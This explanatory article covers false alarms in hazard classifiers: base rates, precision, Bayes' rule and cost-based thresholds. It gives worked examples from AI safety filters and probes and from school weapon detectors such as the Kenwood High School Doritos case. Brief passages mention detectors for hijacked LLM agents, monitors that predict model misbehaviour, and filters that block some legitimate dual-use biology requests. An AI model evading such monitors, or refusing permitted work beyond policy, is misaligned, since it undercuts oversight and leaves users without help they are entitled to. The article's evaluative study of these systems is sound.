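# When harmless technical objects look dangerous to AI hazard classifiers

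## Hazard classifiers, false alarms and base rates

A hazard classifier is an automated system that labels images, files, requests or answers as belonging to a dangerous category or not. Schools connect such systems to their cameras to detect guns. Some 3D-printing companies run them on design files, and AI companies run them on conversations with their language models to detect help with weapons or computer attacks. All of these systems sometimes flag something harmless, such as a tool or a chemistry homework question, which is called a false positive, or false alarm. When a classifier fails to flag a dangerous item, the error is called a false negative, or miss.

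A classifier can raise a false alarm because a harmless thing shares a shape or a word with a dangerous one. When dangerous items are very rare, even an excellent classifier raises mostly false alarms, because it checks so many more harmless items than dangerous ones. Whether that makes it a bad classifier depends on what happens after the alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and surface cues

A hazard classifier typically works in two steps. It turns the input into a score, a single number that runs higher the more the input resembles the dangerous examples from its training. It then compares the score with a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this out for a filter at Google DeepMind that looks for requests for help with computer attacks. The filter is a probe, a small model that reads the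 internal activity of the language model it guards. Call that activity X. The probe computes f(X) + b, where training has fixed the function f and the constant b, and a further function σ maps the result onto the range from 0 to 1. The filter flags the request if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold. The developers choose τ after training, and the choice is a trade. A lower threshold catches more dangerous items and flags more harmless ones; a higher threshold does the reverse. To improve on both counts at once takes a score that separates the two groups better. OpenAI reported an improvement of that sort in September 2026 for its model GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones, though the comparison concerned the model's responses and not a separate filter.

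Training makes a classifier's score respond to any feature that separates the harmless examples from the dangerous ones, even if the feature has nothing to do with the danger. A surface cue is a feature, such as a shape, word or background, that often goes with danger but does not make an item dangerous. For example, a caulking gun has a barrel, a pistol grip and a trigger, but it squeezes out sealant. The nitro group, made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, is found in TNT and also in nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections. A hobbyist's home-made clock, with a bare circuit board, a battery, loose wires and glowing digits, looks much like a bomb in a film.

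Classifiers come to depend on surface cues because the cues are usually useful, but this leads to false alarms on harmless lookalikes, which researchers call hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of the lookalikes. The probe the team chose for further experiments flagged 0.7% and 6.7%. People who work near a hazard for good reasons therefore set off false alarms roughly ten or more times as often as everyone else.

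### Four rates and their denominators

Most confusion about false alarms comes from mixing up four proportions. The important detail to check is the denominator of each one.

| Measure | Out of | The share that |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | all dangerous items | the classifier flags |
| False-positive rate | all harmless items | the classifier flags |
| Precision | all flagged items | are really dangerous |
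| Base rate | all items, before any classifier looks at them | are dangerous |

Developers can measure recall and the false-positive rate in a laboratory, using a set of dangerous examples and a set of harmless ones. People who set off an alarm or have to respond to one care about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A false-positive rate of 0.05% means that 99.95% of harmless items pass without an alarm, not that 99.95% of alarms are correct. Precision can still be almost anything, because it also depends on how common dangerous items are.

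A single accuracy figure can hide poor detection when dangerous items are rare. If 10 items in a million are dangerous, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a less extreme example from a comparison of safety classifiers that reason in writing before they answer with classifiers that answer at once. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless items were flagged, one classifier's recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

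Recall alone is not very informative either, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system has a recall of 94.8% on a set of difficult biology cases and 80.6% on computer security, but it gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures. An outsider cannot judge from them how many biologists the system stops by mistake.

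### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects the four rates. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of dangerous items for each harmless one:

odds of danger after a flag = odds of danger before it × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a dangerous item than a harmless one.

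Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. These are good figures. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flagged 0.05% of real traffic for refusal in a month-long trial. The classifier in the example flags 9 or 10 of the dangerous requests and about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 2%. Before classification, the odds that a request is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,900, which gives about 1 to 53.

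If 1,000 of the million requests are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same classifier still raises about 500 false alarms, so the nuisance to harmless users is about the same. But it also correctly flags 950 dangerous requests, so its precision is about 66%.

The same classifier would reach a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half dangerous and half harmless. Such balanced sets are common. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-screening service, warns that precision on them is a poor guide to how many of a moderator's flags will be wrong when harm is rare, so it also calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Adjusting for the base rate can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and found that, at a base rate of 1%, a single detector had a precision of 57% and a combination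 of several had only 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

The rule can also show how good a classifier must be to reach a given precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses it this way for the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π) ÷ π, where π is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1%, and 99,999 at the first example's base rate of 10 in a million. To reach 99,999, a classifier with 95% recall would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 105,000, some fifty times lower than the one assumed earlier. The paper also proves that rescaling the scores cannot help if the items stay in the same order, because each threshold then has an equivalent on the new scale with the same likelihood ratio.

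The false-positive rate, treated above as fixed, depends on the mix of harmless items, and lookalikes raise it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. When 2% of cases were real attacks, one detector had a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary, 7.6% if about a quarter of them were lookalikes, and 3.9% if all of them were. Test sets differ widely in their share of lookalikes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets its thresholds on 536 harmless prompts, of which 236 come from a set that a model wrote to sound alarming. That share is presumably far larger than in ordinary traffic.

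The base rate is often little more than a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee a model's misbehaviour, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure is based on the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only the closest available proxy. At 8%, more than 99% of the flags from the classifier in the worked example would be correct, so the assumed base rate greatly affects its precision.

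### Axelsson's argument about security alarms

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic statement of the problem for security alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of its test while forgetting how rare the condition being tested for is. Axelsson begins with a medical example, in which a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

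Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with a few dozen workstations. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. If a detector catches all of these and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true. Recall matters much less. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a detector, and that its makers should measure false alarms against the number of attacks they expect, not the number of harmless events.

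The argument also depends on how the network's one security officer, who has other duties, reacts to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this, so he borrowed from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If he is right, low precision wastes the officer's time and also leads the officer to ignore true alarms.

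The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson says the inputs are his own estimates. When he compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, while a few came close to meeting it. He adds that showing that detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they could. He also notes that he had to decide what counts as one event, and chose ten log records.

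That last choice matters just as much for language models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) flags a whole session if any part of it crosses the threshold. It therefore sets its false-positive rate per session, since a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of messages, each independently, about 5% of harmless 100-message sessions would contain a false alarm.

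### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth having

An alarm with a precision of 2% can still be useful. In the first worked example, a flag raises the probability of danger from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 50, so someone looking for the 10 dangerous requests would have to search only 510 requests instead of a million. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes a middle course, which it calls waiting-time policies.

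A more general answer comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an item is dangerous, given everything the classifier has picked up. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item goes wrong only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through goes wrong only if it is dangerous, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

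(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the rule: block when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a classifier should block anything with more than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1%, and it makes sense to block things that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the customer is most likely genuine.

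Whether flagging an item is worthwhile then depends on what the flag triggers. In the first worked example, 10 items in a million are dangerous. Suppose that missing one causes a loss of 10,000 units. A flag might trigger a second check, which is always right and causes a loss of 1 unit; a block, which causes a harmless user a loss of 100; or an armed response, which causes an innocent person a loss of 10,000. These figures are invented to show how the answer changes with the response.

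| What a flag leads to | Cost of a false alarm | Worth it when the probability of danger exceeds | Total cost over a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| A second check | 1 | 0.01% | about 5,500 |
| A block | 100 | 1% | about 55,000 |
| An armed response | 10,000 | 50% | about 5,000,000 |

Every row uses the same classifier, with a precision of 2%, but the responses to a flag have very different results. The second check is well worth doing and the block is worthwhile, while sending armed officers to every flag does fifty times more harm than having no classifier.

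Precision can mislead here because it is an average over all flagged items, while the rule applies to each item separately. Items that barely cross the threshold are less likely to be dangerous than the average. An operator who blocks items should therefore raise the threshold until even the least suspicious blocked item has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. This requires scores that behave like probabilities, and many don't. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers tends to rank items correctly but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1.

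Several AI companies have built a second check into their filters. In the trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe that needs very little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two together marked 0.05% for refusal. More than 99% of the requests the probe flagged were therefore not marked for refusal, and users would have noticed little. Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to a probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a large language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to the large model gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the large model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's filter pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks it or lets it continue.

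The second check also misses some dangerous items. If it recognises 90% of those that reach it, a first-stage recall of 95% falls to about 86% overall. A human checker may also stop believing the alarm, as Axelsson feared. Checking in fewer places helps too. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with impersonation by AI, notes that more false alarms can be acceptable when the response is to call the customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls. Checking only at such high-value moments also raises the base rate among the items checked, which increases precision without any change to the detector.

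The rule doesn't specify whose harm to count. A false alarm harms the person whom the police search or whose question goes unanswered, while a miss may harm strangers. The operator who sets the threshold may be affected mainly by the bad publicity from either error.

### Three things that users call false alarms

People who are flagged tend to call any unwelcome flag a false alarm. The phrase covers three different events, and a fix for one does not fix another.

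In one kind of false alarm, the classifier misidentifies the object. In 2025, for example, a weapon detector at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Such errors are false positives by any definition. They are usually caused by a surface cue, and a better classifier would make fewer of them.

A false alarm is different from a deliberate block on a dual-use item, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI says its filter for GPT-5.6 restricts some help with dual-use laboratory work, including troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. A virologist who is blocked may have an excellent reason for asking, but the classifier has classified the request correctly and applied the policy. A more accurate classifier would not change the result, because someone with a bad reason could send the same words. Knowing who is asking does help, and OpenAI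 runs trusted access schemes that give verified professionals looser filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also treats dual-use as a separate category. It divides its test prompts into benign, dual-use and high-risk, and says a capable model should answer the benign ones and refuse the high-risk ones.

Some false positives come from a safety margin that the operator has deliberately made wide. The policy would allow these items, but the operator has set the boundary so cautiously that harmless neighbours of the dangerous category fall inside it, as Anthropic did with the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. These are real false positives, and the operator expected them. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, for example, they gave errors on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5 and errors on harmless lookalikes a weight of 2, because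 they considered an occasional flag on a lookalike acceptable. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) sought the highest recall that kept the increase in false positives within half a percentage point on ordinary conversations of several turns, and within five points on a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. An operator can narrow such a margin when the classifier improves, or when flagged items go to a second check that takes little compute instead of being blocked.

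The distinction also affects published false positive rates. Suppose 1,000 biologists with honest purposes each send a request, and a filter blocks 100 of the requests. It blocks 80 because the policy forbids helping unverified users with that dual-use topic, and 20 because it misclassified them. The company would report 20 false positives among the 920 requests its policy permits, or about 2%, while the biologists would count 100 among 1,000, or 10%.

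## Weapon detectors in schools and public places

Schools and public venues use two main kinds of automated weapon detector. Some use software on ordinary security cameras to detect guns in plain view. Others are walk-through scanners that respond to metal and can detect weapons in pockets or bags. Most alarms from either kind are false, as one would expect when weapons are rare, but the consequences of a false alarm vary widely. A guard usually responds to a scanner alarm by looking into a bag, whereas police officers pointed guns at a student after a camera alarm at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore.

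### The Kenwood High School alert

Baltimore County Public Schools connects its cameras to software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. The district introduced the system in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. It covered more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count and 9,500 by that of Maryland's inspector general for education. The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to the Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. It then estimates how likely a threat is and sends anything above a set threshold to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who either drop the image or forward it to the district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

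According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety department then checks each alert itself and either validates or cancels it. Staff call the police if they validate the alert, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and some other employees also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

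On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating a bag of Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice. The inspector general later described the image as showing an unidentified item near Allen's hip or pocket, sticking out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle. Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that Allen remembered holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". Omnilert's reviewers thought the image closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it within seconds.

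The alert went out at 7:04 pm to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, one of its safety managers and a police official who works with schools had looked at the images, seen no weapon and cancelled the alert.

The school's principal, Kate Smith, had opened the alert from a text message, paused the linked video and enlarged the picture without noticing the cancellation. At 7:17 Smith reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

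Allen saw about eight police cars pull up. Officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the crisp packet. He remembered wondering, "Was I about to die?" The first news reports described one handcuffed student. In a lawsuit filed a year later, Allen and three friends allege that officers forced all four of them to kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

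### Which step failed

The software raised a false positive, and Omnilert's reviewers, whose job is to catch false positives, passed it on. The district's staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, so neither mistake would have harmed anyone by itself. But the cancelled alert still looked active on the principal's phone, and the principal, whom the district had included only to keep informed, was able to turn it into an emergency call.

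The inspector general's findings, as The Baltimore Banner reported them, support this reading. On a phone screen, a user who zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. Training had also been limited. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance logs. Its spokesperson seemed unsure of the rule, saying at first that the principal had followed protocol and later that administrators should deal directly with central security staff.

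Information was also lost before officers set out. By the district's account, they were responding to a report that described only a suspicious person with a weapon. Responders would want to know that the report began with software, and especially that trained staff had already rejected it. The police department said its officers acted proportionately on the information they had. That may be true, in which case more of the blame falls on the handover.

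Omnilert expressed regret, but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", meaning that it had quickly brought a possible threat to human reviewers. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and said the object still looked like a gun to most people who knew it wasn't one. After police showed him the picture, Allen said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from sharing the image.

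Branch (2025), in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, finds the company's defence alarming in itself and argues that if this outcome counts as success, the systems need questioning. That objection treats the alert and the police response as one, although Omnilert did not order the response. Still, two problems in the process that supposedly worked weaken the company's defence. Omnilert (2023), announcing the Baltimore County contract, advertised a product that covered detection, human verification and notification. At Kenwood, its human verifiers endorsed the software's error, and the principal missed the cancellation in Omnilert's text notifications.

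Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software responds to objects and does not consider race or gender. But skin colour can affect an image classifier's output without being a separate input, so this reasoning does not rule out bias. Comparing false-positive rates between groups would test the software directly, but it would not show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also raised.

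### How often the camera alerts are right

The inspector general also reported that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the district, and fewer than four required a police call. The district received thousands of alerts over the period, so the software must have flagged tens of thousands of objects.

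Guns appear so rarely in front of school cameras that almost everything the software flags is something else, so these numbers do not show that the classifier is unusually bad. If the district received 5,000 alerts, for example, the average camera produced fewer than one alert in two years.

The students' complaint cites the same investigation for its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews notes that the finding was narrower. Some alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and the software can correctly detect a gun-shaped object that doesn't require the police. The system's precision therefore depends on what it is meant to detect. A toy pistol is a false positive if the target is real firearms, but a correct detection if the target is anything that looks like a gun, and the district does tell students not to bring lookalikes.

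Jason Stoddard, head of safety for the school district in Charles County, also in Maryland, said its Omnilert system had produced no false positives. But he also described sending principals pictures of students the system had flagged and contacting the parents of those who had been playing with toy weapons. Evidently he either doesn't count toys as false positives or counts only alerts that bring the police.

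According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that the Kenwood image showed a firearm. If such scores were true probabilities, nine out of ten images with that score would contain a gun. That is hard to reconcile with a system in which fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, even after human reviewers have removed most of the flags. The score is better read as a measure of how closely an object resembles a gun, and a reviewer who took it as a probability would start the review far too ready to see one.

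Under Elkan's cost rule, sending armed officers to an alert with a 1% chance of being real makes sense only if missing a real weapon is at least 99 times as bad as an armed response to an innocent student. Many parents might accept that ratio, given the harm a school shooting does. But the Kenwood alert no longer had even a 1% chance of being real, because three people had examined it and found no weapon.

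### Parkville and the clarinet

On Friday 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that officers searched the building and found no threat. Students waited in a supervised area during the search, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. Under the district's protocol, police come only after safety staff validate an alert. Either the staff could not rule out a gun, which would make the search a reasonable precaution, or the alert bypassed them again.

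A month later, on 9 December, a camera system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Seminole County, Florida. The school locked down and police rushed there, then saw on the security footage that the suspected rifle was a clarinet. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that the student was wearing camouflage and, according to a police report the broadcaster obtained, holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The principal told parents that the student had held the instrument "as if it were a weapon" (Wilkins, *AI Sends School Into Lockdown After It Mistook a Student's Clarinet*).

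Posture seems to have mattered as much as the object in both the Florida and Kenwood cases. Maryland's inspector general insisted that Omnilert had flagged the position and angle of a hand, not the crisp packet itself. Posture is a useful surface cue because people hold guns in characteristic ways, but it influences human reviewers too. ZeroEyes, like Omnilert, employs people to check images before it sends an alert. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and a person looking at the same still image is likely to be misled by the same resemblance. Video, or a call to someone in the corridor, gives the reviewer information the classifier didn't have.

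### The case for the cameras, and what they miss

The argument for camera detectors such as Omnilert's is that they can spot a gun before anyone fires it. The software uses cameras that a school already owns, without facial recognition, and the company promises a near-instant response. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools in 50 districts have installed it. In Baltimore County the monitoring service costs $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student, which is much less than the cost of putting guards at every entrance.

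There is some evidence that weapon detectors help, but it is hard to weigh. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman who had demanded a review after Kenwood, said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. Six guns is a serious number for a school district, but judging the system also requires knowing how many alerts staff checked to find them and whether anyone would have found the guns anyway.

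Recall also can't be measured from counts of alerts, because a gun that the software misses produces no alert. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed the system's limitations. No court has established these allegations. If they are true, the product has missed a gun used in a fatal shooting as well as raising a damaging false alarm.

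### Reviews, retraining and a lawsuit

The first changes in Baltimore County concerned training. Within about a week of the incident, the school district promised to add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior staff. The police agreed to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures. Jones, a former fire chief, supported annual retraining. He had observed that really bad events have "multiple failure points", The Baltimore Banner reported.

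In November 2025, the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that senior school staff and police train twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

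Retraining relies on a frightened principal remembering to look for a cancellation. Charles County removes the opportunity for that mistake by sending alerts only to its security team because, in Stoddard's words, "Principals are not security experts." But a principal may then learn of a real gun later than under Baltimore County's system, though the security team could call the school as soon as it had confirmed one.

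On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that officials deployed the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The inspector general's findings are hard to reconcile with the words "no standards", because a protocol existed and the safety staff followed it. The findings are much more consistent with the narrower allegation that the protocol could not stop a cancelled alert.

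The web page *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes remedies for that gap. Cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone and would tell officers when a call had started with AI. Nobody could override a cancellation without the agreement of designated reviewers. These measures would probably have stopped the police response at Kenwood even if the software, Omnilert's reviewers and the principal had all made the same mistakes. The district still stood by the system after the lawsuit, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

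### Evolv's walk-through scanners

Baltimore City's school system, which is separate from the county's, uses scanners made by Evolv. Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun that the city's contract was worth $5.5 million, about twice the county's $2.6 million deal with Omnilert. After the Kenwood incident, city councilman Mark Conway proposed oversight of the Evolv system too.

A person walks between two of Evolv's pillars without stopping or emptying their pockets. The pillars produce a changing magnetic field, which drives small electric currents through any metal that passes. Those currents create a second, weaker magnetic field, which sensors in the pillars measure. Its strength and timing depend on the kind of metal and on the object's size, shape and orientation. Software compares this electromagnetic signature with those of weapons and everyday items. If the software flags the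 object, a screen shows a guard roughly where it is on the person.

Keys and phones will trigger an ordinary metal detector if a venue sets it to be sensitive. Evolv markets its software as able to ignore such things, so that crowds get in faster and fewer guards have to search people. But the software has to infer what the metal it detects is for, and a signature contains much less information than a picture. An umbrella has a long metal shaft, which is not so different from a gun barrel to a magnetic sensor. A ring binder has a steel spine and closed metal rings, through which current flows easily. A laptop combines a large metal case with hinges and dense components.

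In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Evolv over its claims that its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and that AI made them more accurate than traditional metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and had flagged harmless items such as laptops and binders. According to the complaint, in October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. The FTC said the false alarm rate reached 50% after the school raised the sensitivity. This appears to mean that the scanner wrongly flagged half of the students walking through, in which case it had lost most of its advantage over a metal detector.

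Evolv settled without paying a fine. The settlement prohibits it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy, false alarms, speed and savings on staff, and it gave some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the option to cancel. Evolv's interim chief executive said the case had been about past marketing language, not about whether the scanners were useful. That fairly describes the legal question, but the marketing had made claims about missed weapons and false alarms, the two errors a school needs to know about before it buys a detector.

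Independent evidence on recall is limited. BBC News reported in 2022 that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs when the University of Southern Mississippi's centre for spectator safety tested it. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, and the software has been updated since the test.

### The New York subway trial

In the summer of 2024 New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. They carried out 2,749 scans, which turned up 12 knives and no guns and produced 118 false alarms. From these counts:

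precision = 12 ÷ (12 + 118) = 9.2%

false-positive rate = 118 ÷ (2,749 − 12) = 4.3%

The scanner therefore flagged about one in 23 harmless riders, and about ten of every eleven alarms were false. Because it found only 12 weapons, the long-run share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, allowing for chance alone. At the same rate, police would stop about 43,000 riders without weapons for every million scanned.

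The 9.2% figure counts every knife as dangerous, although many people carry pocket knives for ordinary reasons. The city had promoted the scanners mainly as a way to keep guns out of the subway. Precision for guns was zero, perhaps because nobody who walked through was carrying one. Recall cannot be calculated from the trial because the police did not search everyone the scanner let through.

### Cameras and scanners compared

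| | Camera software | Evolv's scanners |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Visible shapes in video | Metal, including hidden metal |
| Known false alarms | A crisp packet, a clarinet | Laptops, ring binders, umbrellas |
| Who checks a flag | Remote reviewers, who look at images | A guard on the spot, who can open the bag |
| Cost to a harmless person | None if the reviewers catch it; possibly an armed response if not | A short delay and a search |
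| Share of alarms that were right | Under 1% of Baltimore County's forwarded alerts needed police | 9.2% in the subway trial, counting all knives |

The last row does not show that scanners are more accurate, because the Baltimore County figure covers calls to the police and the New York figure covers any knife. Knives on the subway are also much more common than guns in view of a school camera. Scanners can find a weapon in a bag at the entrance. Camera systems can detect a weapon only once it is visible, but they work anywhere the school has a camera.

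Scanners and camera systems also differ in how their errors affect people. Scanner errors slightly inconvenience many people, and a school whose scanner flags half its students will notice the queue at the door on the first morning. Students flagged by a camera system usually never hear of it, because a reviewer dismisses the image, but occasionally an error does someone serious harm. The average inconvenience in Baltimore County could be low, but a month after the incident Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him.

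A human check is also more decisive at a scanner than in remote review. A guard can open the bag, find a ring binder and let the student through. A remote reviewer who recognises a crisp packet can only send a correction, which must then reach everyone who received the original alert.

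## A thermometer labelled as a gun

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries ordered temperature checks at stations and airports. Staff used hand-held infrared thermometers, which typically have a pistol grip and a trigger. In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated systems, publicised a mistake by Google Vision Cloud, a commercial image-labelling service. The service had given the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

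Two separate photographs differ in many ways besides skin colour, so a second test changed only the hand. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". The test then used the same picture with a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand. In *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, reported that the label changed to "monocular". His later articles give the new label as "tool"; the service returns several labels for each image, so both may be right. The service did not recognise the thermometer in either version, which Kayser-Bril attributes to most training sets containing very few pictures of such thermometers.

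By 6 April the "gun" label had gone. Tracy Frey, a Google director, called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. She said Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", but no evidence of systemic bias, and had adjusted the confidence scores. According to Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the service now shows the label only when its confidence is very high.

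In effect, Google raised the threshold for one label, accepting more missed guns in return for fewer false alarms. But if a darker hand raises the gun score, it still does after this change. Google had used a more drastic version of this fix after Google Photos labelled two dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. The company stopped showing the label at all, even on pictures of gorillas. That was workable for a photo album, but removing the gun label would leave a weapon detector unable to report guns.

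### What one edited picture can establish

The overlay test shows that the hand's appearance affected the label on that picture, but not necessarily that skin colour did, because an overlay can also flatten shading and change the contrast between hand and object. Painting the hand in its original colour, or darkening a light-skinned hand, would help separate these effects.

One picture cannot show how often such errors happen, or whether they mainly affect dark-skinned people. Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and concluded that this might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias". She wrote that more rigorous testing was needed before anyone could say the system was biased.

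Even a fairly small test can detect a strong bias. Suppose an auditor edits the hand's skin colour in many photographs and keeps the pairs in which only one version is labelled "gun". If skin colour made no systematic difference, that version would be the one with the darker hand in about half of these pairs. A single pair therefore can't show the general direction. Six independent pairs that all went the same way would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce such a one-sided result only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time.

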